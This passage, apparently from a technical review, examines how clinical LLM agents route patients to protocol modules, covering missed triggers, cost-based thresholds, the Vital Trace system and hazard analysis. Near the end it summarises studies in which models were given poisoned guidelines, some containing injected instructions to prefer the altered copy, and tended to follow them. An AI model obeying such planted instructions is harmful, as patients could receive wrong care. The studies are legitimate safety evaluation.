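A tree of modules could work the same way, with the LLM first choosing between branches such as injury and illness. But it would share a weakness with Deng and colleagues' decision trees, where one mistake near the top cuts off everything below. When experts chose the criteria from scratch, the tree router's recall was 69.4%, so it missed nearly a third of the criteria they chose. That may be tolerable when grading a chatbot, but a clinical designer would do better to check the red-flag modules on every case, outside the tree.

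*TriAgent* (2026) reports a more worrying result from tests on 1,000 real emergency visits, a third of which the triage nurse had placed in the most urgent category. An LLM rewrote each patient's hospital notes as an incomplete first-person account. Another LLM, GPT-5-nano, then assigned a level of urgency based on the account, the vital signs and how the patient arrived. Working alone or with five similar past cases, GPT-5-nano found at most 14.7% of the critical patients. It mostly chose the less urgent levels, even with detailed triage rules in its prompt.

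GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might do considerably better. The paper's rerun with Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested the full system, so it doesn't show how well that model would triage by itself. The result is still a warning, because a router that leans towards the usual answer will look sensible on most patients but miss those with rare and dangerous conditions.

### Mixtures

HemaGuide, an agent for blood cancers, combines a fixed rule with an LLM call. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes its three modes. Guideline mode follows a treatment flowchart for the patient's disease. Advanced mode adds similar past cases and published research. Molecular mode interprets genetic changes in the cancer.

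If the record contains molecular genetics data, a rule sends the case to molecular mode without calling an LLM. For other cases, an LLM receives a summary and a description of each mode, and chooses one. If the system does not recognise the diagnosis and the record has no molecular data, another rule sends the case to advanced mode, which searches past cases from every disease group. This fallback avoids applying the wrong disease's flowchart to the patient.

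This division of work is sensible because software can check whether genetic data are present, but no field in the record shows whether a case is too unusual for the guideline. HemaGuide finds the genetic data under a standard heading, so a hospital that uses a different heading would need to change that step.

Zoller and colleagues tested the parts of the system on 15 cases, five for each mode, comparing its recommendations with the decisions of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists. The flowcharts alone matched the board in all five guideline cases but in only one of the five advanced cases. The full agent, which chose the mode itself, matched in 13 of the 15. Sending an advanced case to guideline mode would therefore probably be harmful. Sending a guideline case to advanced mode looks less harmful, since advanced mode also receives the flowchart. The match rates are rough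 with so few cases, but designers can still use the difference between the two mistakes.

*TriAgent* instead uses an LLM to work out the patient's main complaint from the account. A conventional classifier then combines the complaint with the vital signs and manner of arrival to estimate the probability that the patient is critical. If the probability passes 0.183, the system labels the patient critical and recommends escalation to a second LLM component, the orchestrator, which chooses the next steps.

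This system found 85.0% of the critical patients. Much of the improvement may come from training, because the classifier had learned from 415,423 other visits in the same database, while the LLM alone had not. A hospital without comparable data could not expect the same gain from the architecture.

The LLM steps also made the mixture less predictable. Over three runs, the decision whether to use the emergency route stayed the same for 93.3% of patients, but the exact urgency level stayed the same for only 50%. The classifier always gives the same output for the same input, but the LLM worded the main complaint differently from run to run.

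The published figures also suggest a problem at the last step. If the system found 85.0% of the 334 critical patients, it labelled about 284 of them critical, but only 216 of all 1,000 patients took the emergency route. The figures may come from different runs, but if they don't, at least 68 patients correctly labelled critical stayed on the slower route, which testing the classifier alone would not reveal.

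A reasonable design for a clinical router would let fixed rules select a module whenever a measured value meets its trigger. An LLM could add modules based on the notes but could not remove one that a rule had selected. The rules would protect the constructed patient if the nurse entered both pressures in the right fields. If not, the LLM might still select the module from the notes. This design would produce more false triggers, and how many are acceptable depends on the module.

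### Setting the activation threshold

A router that produces probabilities needs a threshold for selecting each module, and the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the module, C_miss the harm from a missed trigger and C_false the harm from a false trigger. A correct decision counts as zero harm.

- If the router skips the module, the expected cost is p × C_miss.
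- If the router activates it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false.

Activating is better when (1 − p) × C_false is less than p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss). The router should therefore select the module when:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose skipping the dissection module when it is needed is 50 times as bad as running it needlessly. With losses of 50 and 1, the threshold for activating it is a probability of 1/51, or about 0.02. For a patient with a 0.1 probability of needing the module, skipping it has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and activating it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The router should activate it, even though nine out of ten such activations will be false triggers.

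Only the relative severity of the two errors matters, so designers can ask clinicians how many needless dissection assessments they would accept to avoid missing a patient who needed one. The answer will be a judgement, but it is easier to discuss than a bare threshold.

The formula also gives the relative costs that a threshold implies. *TriAgent*'s threshold of 0.183 would be right if missing a critical patient were about 4.5 times as bad as a needless escalation. Its developers tuned the threshold on separate data and did not derive it from costs, but a hospital that considers a miss much more than 4.5 times as bad should lower it. Marrakchi and Matei's untested probabilistic route uses one threshold for every protocol, and its measure of routing error counts missed and false triggers equally. Equal costs imply a threshold of 0.5, at which the router would skip the dissection module for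 the patient with a probability of 0.1.

#### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The calculation works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten patients given a probability of 0.1 should need the module. Marrakchi and Matei require this of their probabilistic route. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is not an 80% probability, and neither is an LLM's stated confidence of 80%, unless someone has checked such statements against real cases.

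Suppose a router gives each patient in a group a probability of 0.01 of needing the dissection module, but 5% of them actually need it. The router skips the module for all of them because 0.01 is below the threshold. With the same losses for each type of error, skipping the module gives an average loss of 2.5 per patient, while activating it would give 0.95.

A low threshold makes such errors harder to find. If the router is well calibrated, 1,000 patients with probabilities near 0.02 will include only about 20 who need the module, so checking calibration in that range takes a lot of data. Calibration can also change with the mix of patients. *TriAgent* reports well-calibrated probabilities on a test set in which a third of patients were critical. Most emergency departments see a much smaller share, so a hospital would have to check calibration again on its own patients.

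#### Why each module needs its own costs

A missed aortic dissection can kill the patient, while a missed ankle fracture more often means pain and a second visit. If failing to trigger an ankle X-ray module were given a weight of 4 and triggering it needlessly a weight of 1, its threshold would be 0.2, ten times as high as for dissection. RubricsTree also varies its threshold, but it has an LLM set a lower one for questions that look like emergencies. This helps only if the LLM recognises the emergency, and it leaves no stated weights for clinicians to review.

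The consequences of a false trigger depend on what the module does. A dissection module that goes straight to a CT scan exposes the patient to radiation and injected dye. One that first asks a nurse to measure the pressure in the other arm adds little risk or work, so it can run at a much lower probability of dissection. The router can then use the new reading to make a better decision about the scan. Splitting a module this way is often more useful than debating the exact threshold.

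The formula simplifies by treating each module separately. A needless heart-attack module is usually a nuisance, but for a patient with a dissection it could lead to dangerous antiplatelet treatment. With dozens of modules at low thresholds, many patients would also falsely trigger several at once, and staff might stop reading the output.

A designer may therefore limit how many modules can run. The router should then rank modules by how much running each would reduce expected loss, not by probability. Suppose the constructed patient has a 0.6 probability of needing a muscle-strain module, with losses of 1 for a false trigger and 2 for a miss. Running that module reduces expected loss by 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. Running the dissection module, which he has a 0.1 probability of needing, reduces it by 5 − 0.9 = 4.1. If only one can run, ranking by probability would choose the muscle-strain module and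 omit the dissection module, which could save his life.

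## What the selected module makes the agent do

If the router leaves out a module, the agent may never look for the facts that module requires. The table shows how two invented modules could direct an agent assessing the constructed patient with sudden chest pain.

| | Heart-attack module | Dissection module |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is part of the heart muscle losing its blood supply? | Does he need a scan of the aorta? |
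| Facts sought | Heart tracing, troponin, time since the pain began | Type and spread of the pain, systolic pressure in both arms |
| Rules it may cite | A heart-attack guideline | The list of high-risk features for dissection |
| Tools | A calculator for heart-attack risk | A calculator for dissection risk, a request form for a CT aortogram |
| Form of the answer | Low, medium or high risk | Scan or no scan |

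If only the heart-attack module ran, the agent could fill in every field correctly without comparing the blood pressure in the patient's two arms, and the finished answer would not show that it had skipped this check.

In MedDEx, a system by Lu and colleagues that runs guidelines as code, the LLM extracts only the facts that the selected guideline's conditions use, so other findings cannot affect the path through the guideline. The LLM has the whole record again when it writes the answer, but it must stay within the decisions that the code permits.

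*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement, in which every step of a pathway has defined inputs, outputs, fallback conditions and review requirements. An unregistered input stops the pathway. This would be inconvenient on a busy ward, but staff would know that the input did not fit the pathway.

### What a narrow view gains and loses

Giving the agent less to read makes it more accurate. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3,200 clinical scenarios. When the prompt contained only the relevant excerpt of a guideline, 3.83% of the answers departed from the guideline. When it contained the whole guideline, 7.61% did, partly because the model more often missed steps that applied to one branch.

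The excerpt also caused the model to omit needed treatments. In some scenarios, such as those with a complication, the treatment appeared only in a section the model had not received. An LLM sorted the errors into these groups and no clinician checked the sorting, so the groups show what kinds of error occur but don't reliably show how often.

Extra text lowered performance more in Lu and colleagues' tests, which used a much smaller model. The model's score for agreement with clinicians' lung cancer treatment plans fell from 65.5 to 49.8 out of 100 when the prompt contained all nine guidelines instead of only the selected one.

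The same tests show roughly how much a wrong selection worsens the plan. With the patient's facts and cancer stage already supplied, an LLM choosing from a list of treatment scenarios matched the one in the clinicians' plan in 38.3% of cases, compared with 79.9% for coded rules. Yet letting the LLM choose lowered agreement on the finished plan by only 4.7 points. Neighbouring scenarios in lung cancer may share many of the same treatments, or the score may be too coarse to show the difference. Heart attack and dissection have much less in common, so confusing them could make the plan far worse.

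A module can also be built around the wrong question. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI, describes a prescribing cascade, in which a doctor prescribes one drug to treat the side effects of another. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, missed the cascade and, based on guidelines, recommended a higher dose of furosemide, a diuretic, when the dose should have been lowered. If a module covers only how much diuretic to give, the agent has nowhere to record that another drug caused the problem.

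### How Vital Trace works

*Vital Trace* includes its equations and the prompts for all four of its agents, so readers can follow a selection through the whole system. The system predicts whether staff will start an intensive care patient on a vasopressor, breathing support or kidney support within the next 6 or 12 hours. It also predicts deterioration, defined as the start of any of the three.

At each step t, the system receives a packet, xₜ, that summarises the patient's measurements, trends and treatments. The software creates a new packet when something important changes, such as oxygen falling below a threshold. The system also has a fixed library of rules, P, and a patient state, Sₜ, which consists of five scores, each from 0 to 5, for instability in the circulation, breathing, kidneys, metabolism and inflammation. Four agents, all using the same LLM, then run one after another.

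| Agent | Equation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Rₜ = Router(xₜ, P) | Up to three active rules |
| Reasoner | p̂ₜ = Reasoner(xₜ, Rₜ, Sₜ) | Four probabilities, the actions staff are likely to take, and the rules that support them |
| Auditor | aₜ = Auditor(p̂ₜ, Rₜ, Sₜ, xₜ) | Pass or fail, with a list of issues |
| Steward | Sₜ₊₁ = Steward(Sₜ, xₜ, Rₜ, p̂ₜ, aₜ) | The patient state for the next step |

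The Router's selection, Rₜ, is an input to every later agent. The full library is an input only to the Router.

The Auditor's LLM writes notes on any problems, but fixed code determines whether the result passes or fails. After a failure, the Router and Reasoner try once more. If the second attempt also fails, the system falls back on cautious predictions and keeps only high-confidence outputs that the rules support.

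The printed prompts differ from the equations in a few places. The Reasoner's listed inputs omit the patient state, although its instructions refer to that state. The Steward's listed inputs omit the packet. The Reasoner's output format also has fields for three probabilities but not for the probability of deterioration. The working code may not have these gaps.

Each rule acts as a very small module and has six fields. SHOCK_03, for example, covers low blood pressure:

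| Field | Entry for SHOCK_03 |
|---|---|
| Identifier | SHOCK_03 |
| Trigger | MAP below 65 within a recent period |
| State update | Raise the circulation score |
| Severity | High |
| Relevant targets | Vasopressor, deterioration |
| Counterfactual candidates | Give fluids, adjust vasopressors |

The last field lists changes that researchers can simulate to see whether the predicted risk falls. It does not generate treatment advice.

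The library has 21 rules: four for shock, three for breathing, two for the kidneys, three for infection, four for metabolism, four for recovery and one for general deterioration. The recovery rules lower the scores when a patient improves. In one stay the paper describes, the Router activated shock rules as lactate rose from 3.3 to 4.4 mmol/L, before the patient's blood pressure dropped. It added SHOCK_03 when mean arterial pressure reached 60, and later switched to a recovery rule.

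### Six rules for three places

That patient's problems came mostly from one body system. The limit of three active rules matters more when several organs are failing.

A hypothetical woman in intensive care matches at least six rules. Her MAP has stayed below 60 mmHg for an hour, and her lactate has risen from 2.0 to 3.6 mmol/L. Her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, has risen from 1.0 to 1.8 mg/dL. Her blood oxygen saturation is low, at 87% on two readings.

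| Rule | What matches | Predictions it is relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| SHOCK_01 | Rising lactate | Vasopressor, deterioration |
| SHOCK_03 | Low MAP | Vasopressor, deterioration |
| SHOCK_04 | Persistently low MAP with rising lactate | Vasopressor, deterioration |
| RESP_03 | Low oxygen | Breathing support, deterioration |
| RENAL_01 | Rising creatinine | Kidney support, deterioration |
| GEN_01 | Problems in circulation, breathing and kidneys together | Deterioration |

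Of the 20 ways to choose three of these six rules, only three include a rule for each kind of support. Each of those combines RESP_03, RENAL_01 and one of the shock rules.

The Router is instructed to select the rules that best match the facts and to prefer trends and abnormal findings. Its prompt has no instruction to cover different organs. The three shock rules would meet these criteria and fill every place, even though SHOCK_04 already covers the findings behind the other two.

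The choice of module changes the patient state. Suppose her circulation score starts at 1 and her breathing and kidney scores start at 0. The paper does not give the size of each rule's update, so assume that SHOCK_01, RENAL_01 and GEN_01 add 1 point to each score they affect and the other three rules add 2.

| Rules selected | Circulation | Breathing | Kidneys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOCK_01, SHOCK_03, SHOCK_04 | 5 (the maximum) | 0 | 0 |
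| SHOCK_03, SHOCK_04, GEN_01 | 5 (the maximum) | 1 | 1 |
| SHOCK_04, RESP_03, RENAL_01 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With three shock rules, the state describes a woman with severe circulatory failure and no lung or kidney problems. In the terms used for modules, RESP_03 and RENAL_01 are missed triggers, although both findings were in the packet and the Router may have recognised them.

### Why later agents may not repair the omission

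The published prompts suggest that the other three agents would have trouble adding the missing problems back, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

The Reasoner has the best chance of flagging a need for breathing support. It receives the packet, including the oxygen readings, and its output always has a field for that need, where it could give a high probability. But it is allowed to cite only rules that the Router selected, and none of the three shock rules mentions oxygen.

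The Auditor's prompt requires every issue to be "grounded in active_rules" and forbids the Auditor from introducing new rules. It can object that the Reasoner ignored a shock rule, but it has no basis for objecting that RESP_03 is missing. It could even count a correct warning about her breathing as an error, because it also checks for "unsupported predictions". If the audit then failed twice, the fallback could discard the warning because no active rule supported it.

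The Steward's printed inputs are the old state, the prediction, the audit and the identifiers of the active rules. Without the packet, the Reasoner's prediction would be its only source of information about her oxygen. Her breathing score would probably stay at 0, and the Reasoner would start the next step with a state that shows no breathing problem. However, one line of the Steward's prompt lets it list rules that the evidence supports as well as the active ones, so a repair is still possible.

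The Router also runs again on each new packet. It does not use the patient state, so the earlier omission would not bias its next choice, but nothing in the state could correct that choice either. If her findings stayed the same, the Router would probably choose the same rules. Once her lactate stopped rising, SHOCK_01 and SHOCK_04 would no longer match, and RESP_03 would compete with fewer rules. The agent might therefore address her breathing only after her circulation had begun to improve.

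CDR-Agent has a related weakness, since its default values turn unrecorded findings into negative ones. In Vital Trace, the finding is recorded, but the agents may have no rule for using it.

Carrying information forward can cause errors too. *RealICU* (2026) tested LLM agents that kept written insights about each intensive care patient. Without these insights, the agents' top five suggestions included a correct action more often (a score of 0.601, up from 0.526). The agents also tended to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the full set of treatments before ruling out contraindications. An agent given only shock rules might be especially prone to this. Vital Trace's numerical scores leave less room for speculation than written insights, and they seemed to help in its own tests.

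### What the Vital Trace tests measured

The developers used records of 1,000 intensive care stays from each of two databases, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They tested seven LLMs and reported two main measures, each averaged over the four predictions.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the system ranks packets by risk. It is the probability that a randomly chosen packet that came before the event gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

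AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarises how precise the system's warnings are as the threshold is lowered to catch more events. Random guessing gets an AUPRC about equal to the share of packets that came before an event, which averaged 0.16 across the four predictions in MIMIC-IV. AUPRC is often more informative for rare events, because a system can rank most patients correctly and still give many false warnings for every true one.

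The best results came from Llama-3.3-70B on MIMIC-IV. The developers then removed one part of the system at a time. In the table, perfectly calibrated probabilities would have a calibration error of zero.

| Version | AUROC (95% interval) | AUPRC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.834 (0.739–0.935) | 0.502 | 0.089 |
| Without the Router | 0.767 (0.513–0.790) | 0.333 | 0.238 |
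| Without the Auditor | 0.752 (0.500–0.769) | 0.294 | 0.239 |
| Without the patient state | 0.759 (0.526–0.760) | 0.394 | 0.233 |
| Without the rule library | 0.762 (0.539–0.769) | 0.298 | 0.236 |

Removing the Router lowered both measures, but the AUROC intervals overlap, so chance could explain some of the difference. The paper's text attributes the largest falls in AUPRC to removing the Router or the rule library, but its table shows the largest fall after removing the Auditor. All four removals had similar effects on AUROC and calibration, which makes it hard to credit the Router in particular.

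The results on eICU are harder to interpret. Given the reported share of packets with each event, guessing would give an average AUPRC of about 0.40, and the full system with Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.393. Yet its AUROC was 0.637, clearly better than guessing. Perhaps the scores and the shares describe different samples. The system's speed also suggests this, since one pass through MIMIC-IV's 80,064 packets would take about six weeks at 70 to 85 minutes per 100 packets on four processors. The intervals in the table are also very wide for a sample of that size.

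The biggest gap for someone building a router is that the main results do not report how often the Router chose the right rules. They report that, for Llama-3.3-70B on MIMIC-IV, 7.1% of outputs violated the protocol and 9.2% failed the audit. Both checks seem to compare the prediction with the active rules. If so, a system that chose three shock rules for the hypothetical woman and followed them perfectly would pass, even if they were the wrong rules.

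Some evidence counts against the worry about breathing problems. With Llama-3.3-70B on MIMIC-IV, AUROC for breathing support was 0.855, compared with 0.730 for agents that exchanged free text, the largest gain among the three kinds of support. But the limit of three matters only when more than three rules match, and an average over all packets could hide poor results on the packets where it does.

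Vital Trace predicts risk and does not prescribe treatment. In a system that recommends tests or drugs, the same omission could leave a necessary step out of the patient's plan.

### When the guideline in the prompt is wrong

An agent given the wrong module could still protect the patient by objecting that the module does not fit. Few experiments test this directly, but several recent ones test something similar by giving models wrong, altered or outdated medical text and recording what they do with it.

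*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest in design. It tested 20 models on 33 questions, written for the study, about a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The models were tested with the right guideline passages, with the right passages mixed with distracting ones, and with plausible passages from the wrong part of the guideline. The main results table gives only one accuracy figure per model for each type of question, so it doesn't show how accuracy changed between these conditions, which someone testing a router would want to know. Most models answered every multiple-choice question correctly but did worse on yes/no questions.

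In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would object to absurd evidence. They took 203 questions about medical trial results and replaced the treatment named in the questions and trial reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object or a toxic substance. No model refused to answer, and one answer described a SIM card as a flat and possibly absorbable material. The models sometimes answered "uncertain" without the trial reports, but did so far less often with them.

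A prompt that encouraged scepticism did not help much. Even with that prompt, the altered treatments raised each model's average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. Larger models were not consistently better. Mo and colleagues also flagged the implausible evidence for two small models, which still tended to follow it.

These results probably overstate the danger for a clinical agent. The questions were about what the studies had found, so following a strange study was partly right. A model that has to plan a real patient's care might object more often. The tested models are also well behind the best current ones.

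Outdated guidance is a more ordinary problem, since a catalogue may contain an old version of a module alongside the new one. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The models recognised that the advice had changed in 87.4% to 98.0% of cases, but fully adopted the change in only 50.7% to 77.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on both measures.

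Partial adoption is not always harmful. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and judged that 144 had not fully adopted the revision, of which 61 were clinically wrong. Fewer answers simply repeated old advice. The small model Qwen3-4B retained outdated content in 5.9% of its answers. Instructing it to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but did not significantly increase full adoption.

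The models in that experiment were given the newer evidence. A router that selects only the old module would leave the agent with nothing to compare it against. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven models had difficulty rejecting outdated recommendations across 4,290 scenarios and often endorsed conflicting advice.

Models can be good at spotting an old version when its label shows that it is old. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues gave 21 models 500 written cases, each with a genuine guideline and an altered copy, and asked which was more trustworthy. The models chose the genuine one 59.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy depended heavily on how the guideline had been altered.

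| Change to the guideline | Genuine guideline chosen |
|---|---|
| Relabelled as an archived version from 2008 | 93% |
| Added instructions to the model to prefer this copy or give a definite plan | 62% |
| Reversed a recommendation | 60% |
| Extended the advice to the wrong patients | 54% |
| Removed or reversed a reason not to use a treatment | 54% |
| Removed a safety warning | 42% |

A wrongly selected module would usually have a current label and genuine text, so the models' success with archived versions offers little reassurance. The result for guidelines meant for the wrong patients is more relevant, and it was close to chance. However, the test made models choose between two guidelines rather than judge whether a single one fits, and it left out the strongest current models. The best performer, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose correctly 78.2% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, the model behind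 Vital Trace's best results, chose correctly 50.8% of the time and picked the first guideline in 82% of cases.

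## Tracing how misrouting harms a patient

Since an agent may follow the wrong module without flagging the error, designers need to work out in advance what each wrong selection could lead to. Engineers call this hazard analysis. For each way a component can fail, they write down what would happen next, how bad it would be and who could notice in time.

For a router, the list starts with the missed trigger, the false trigger and the wrong module. Two other errors should have their own rows because simple counts tend to hide them. An incomplete set means the router selected only some of the modules the patient needed. A late selection means the router selected the right module too late for it to do the most good. The table gives invented entries for the dissection module.

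| Error | Example | Likely recommendation | Severity | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed trigger | No module runs for a man with sudden chest and back pain | Pain relief and a routine wait | Can be fatal | A doctor who examines him, if one sees him soon |
| False trigger | A nurse mistypes a blood pressure | A needless CT aortogram | Usually minor | A nurse who repeats the measurement |
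| Wrong module | The heart-attack module runs instead | Antiplatelet drugs and no scan of the aorta | Can be fatal | The nurse who measured both arms |
| Incomplete set | The tear has caused a stroke, and only the stroke module runs | A drug that dissolves clots | Can be fatal | A doctor who asks about chest pain |
| Late selection | The module runs an hour after a nurse gave antiplatelet drugs | A scan, but with a higher risk of bleeding | Serious | A pharmacist who saw the drug order |

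If the agent selects an incomplete set of modules, it has missed the trigger for the module left out, but the error is harder to spot because the agent still produces a finished plan. Testers can miss late selection entirely if they only compare the modules selected by the end of a visit with those the patient needed, because a module selected an hour late then counts as a success.

Late selection is a particular risk in conversations. *SIM-UT* (2026) draws on three health chatbots and describes how a medical emergency can surface during an otherwise routine exchange, mainly because people disclose more to a chatbot than to a person. A router that chose a diet module from the first message and never ran again would miss chest pain mentioned in the tenth message.

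The last column needs the most thought. "A clinician" is too vague an entry, because that person has to see the finding that contradicts the module, have a reason to think about it, and have time to act. Software has similar limits. For example, Vital Trace's Auditor may not add a rule that the Router left out.

### The heart-attack module and a torn aorta

Suppose that the constructed patient, with his sudden chest pain and different pressures in his two arms, does have a dissection, and that the router selects only the heart-attack module. His care might then go like this:

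1. The agent requests a heart tracing, which shows no clear sign of a blocked artery. This doesn't rule out a heart attack, so the agent continues.
2. The agent requests a troponin test. The result is slightly raised, which can happen in a dissection as well as in a heart attack.
3. The agent enters his details into the heart-attack calculator and gets a medium risk.
4. The agent cites the heart-attack guideline and recommends two antiplatelet drugs, a kind of blood thinner.
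5. A doctor who also suspects a heart attack approves the recommendation, and a nurse gives the drugs.
6. Two hours later, another doctor notices the two blood pressures and orders a CT aortogram, which shows the tear. He now needs urgent surgery while his blood is less able to clot.

The router selected the wrong protocol before the agent started. Every step the agent then took was correct for a suspected heart attack, so a reviewer who checked those steps against the heart-attack guideline would find no mistake.

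The doctor's approval in step 5 is quite plausible, since some doctors in the Swedish review of missed dissections made the same mistake. The rarity of dissection can mislead both doctors and routers, so they will tend to be wrong about the same patients. The doctor is therefore a weaker safeguard than one whose errors were unrelated to the router's.

The module may also keep a model from using some of its medical knowledge. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. The tool never rated the urgency too low in four textbook emergencies, including aortic dissection. But a heart attack also belongs in the emergency department, so this doesn't show that the tool could distinguish a heart attack from a dissection. That distinction matters for the constructed patient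 because the danger to him begins after he arrives at the emergency department.

### Harm from a false trigger

Suppose a 34-year-old woman has chest pain after a week of coughing. The pain came on gradually and doesn't spread. A nurse measures her systolic pressure at 124 mmHg in the right arm and 118 in the left, but types the left reading as 98. The recorded difference is 26 mmHg, so a fixed rule selects the dissection module. The agent finds one high-risk feature and recommends a CT aortogram.

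The scan shows a normal aorta and a small spot on her lung. The spot is harmless, but she needs another scan three months later to confirm this. Meanwhile, a man with a suspected stroke has waited 20 minutes longer for the scanner. He may suffer the worst harm from the typing error, and nothing in his record would link that harm to the router.

In intensive care, a false trigger can lead directly to treatment. If a sensor placed too high set off the low-pressure module, staff might start a vasopressor that the patient did not need. Vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm or reduce blood flow to the fingers and gut. The drug would also raise the displayed pressure above the trigger's cutoff, so the treatment would seem to have worked.

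Many false triggers that are minor individually can also do harm together. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, warns that excessive urgency can create unnecessary demand for care, and cites research linking crowded emergency departments to delays and worse outcomes. The crowding a chatbot causes depends on where it sends people. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 83 of 128 responses to cases that people could have monitored at home. It mostly recommended a scheduled doctor's visit, and never an emergency department.

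### Estimating the risk

A hazard table shows what could go wrong but not which error to fix first. A simple formula helps with that:

Risk = Σⱼ Σₖ P(j) × P(k given j) × P(unsafe advice given j and k) × P(not caught given j and k)

Here j is the module the patient needed and k is the one the router selected, which can be "none". The four factors are, in order, how often patients need module j, how often the router then selects k, how often that selection leads to unsafe advice, and how often nobody catches the advice before it affects care. The sum covers every pair of modules.

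The table applies the formula to 10,000 people with chest pain. All the probabilities are invented.

| Needed | Selected | P(j) | P(k given j) | P(unsafe advice) | P(not caught) | Misrouted patients | Patients with uncaught unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection | Heart attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 50 | 21 |
| Heart attack | Muscle strain | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 140 | 14 |
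| Muscle strain | Heart attack | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1,200 | 6 |
| Total | | | | | | 1,390 | 41 |

People with muscle strain make up 86% of the misrouted patients but only 15% of those who receive uncaught unsafe advice. Halving the router's error rate for muscle strain would prevent 600 wrong selections but only 3 cases of uncaught unsafe advice. Halving it for dissection would prevent only 25 wrong selections but 10 or 11 such cases. A team that judged its router by overall accuracy would probably focus on muscle strain, even though reducing dissection errors would prevent more unsafe advice.

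The formula also includes pairs where j = k, because the right module can still give bad advice. If 1% of the other 8,610 patients received such advice and staff missed half of those cases, that would add about 43 patients. A perfect router would then remove only about half of the total risk.

The formula counts all unsafe advice as equally bad, so each row also needs a severity weight, much like the costs used to set activation thresholds. The formula can handle incomplete sets if j and k stand for sets of modules. For late selection, the designer can make "dissection module, an hour late" a separate value of k.

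P(k given j) has to be estimated from labelled cases. *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations* reports one such estimate for a chatbot's crisis detector. Its recall on 178 test messages was 0.83, so the chance that it selected nothing when someone was in crisis was 0.17. Its precision was 0.98, but 104 of the 178 messages described a crisis. If only 100 of 10,000 messages did, the same error rates would produce 83 correct alerts and roughly 270 false ones, a precision of about 24%. P(j) should therefore be estimated from the people who will use the system, not from the test set.

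### Wrong protocols on a Belgian telephone line

The third factor, how often a wrong selection leads to unsafe advice, is hard to estimate without cases to review. The best evidence comes from telephone operators who choose protocols for callers. In Belgium, people can call 1733 outside office hours about problems that are not life-threatening. An operator, usually without medical training, chooses a digital protocol and follows its flow chart to a level of care, from a planned appointment to an ambulance.

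Schoenmakers, Delmeiren and colleagues (2021), in *The implementation of the nationwide out-of-hours phone number 1733 in Belgium*, audited 202 calls handled under 18 primary care protocols. The auditors would have sent 76 to another protocol. In 48 of those, the operator had failed to recognise a keyword, much like a router missing a trigger. Another 13 had no suitable protocol, and the rest involved other operator errors or communication problems.

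| | Right level of care | Wrong level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Right protocol | 100 | 27 |
| Wrong protocol | 57 | 18 |

The paper describes both the group of 57 calls and the group of 27 as having the wrong protocol and the right level of care. The 27 probably had the right protocol and the wrong level, so the table lists them that way. Even with this correction, the table gives 75 wrong protocols and 45 wrong levels, while the paper gives totals of 76 and 46. Some of the paper's percentages don't match its counts either, so the counts are safer to use.

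On this reading, 57 of the 75 calls under a wrong protocol still reached the right level of care. Choosing the wrong protocol made surprisingly little difference, since the level of care was wrong in 24% of those calls and in 21% of calls under the right protocol. One likely reason is that 175 of the 202 calls went to the ordinary out-of-hours service, so two different protocols could easily send a caller to the same service. With modules that recommend particular drugs, a wrong choice of module would be less likely to produce the right recommendation by chance.

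In nine of the 18 calls with both errors, the auditors judged that the operator had chosen too low a level of care. The paper also describes two cases in which an operator referred someone to out-of-hours primary care when they should have had an ambulance.

Schoenmakers and colleagues separately audited 164 calls that operators had assigned to "unwell for no clear reason", a kind of fallback route. In 51 of them, the operator had missed a keyword that pointed to a more specific protocol. Choosing an inappropriate protocol led to the wrong level of care in 25 calls, and the level was too low in 13 of these. Cases sent to a fallback route can therefore include those with missed triggers as well as unusual ones.

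General practitioners also assessed 250 patients on arrival and judged that only two had needed a higher level of care. This result is reassuring about the service overall, but the sample could not include anyone who became too ill to get there or who went elsewhere.

### When health chatbots miss an emergency

Researchers have also tested publicly available health chatbots, in which a trigger often brings up a warning or a helpline number instead of a full protocol.

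ChatGPT Health has a crisis banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 14 written cases of people with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. The banner appeared for only four of the cases and in none of the 160 responses to the other ten.

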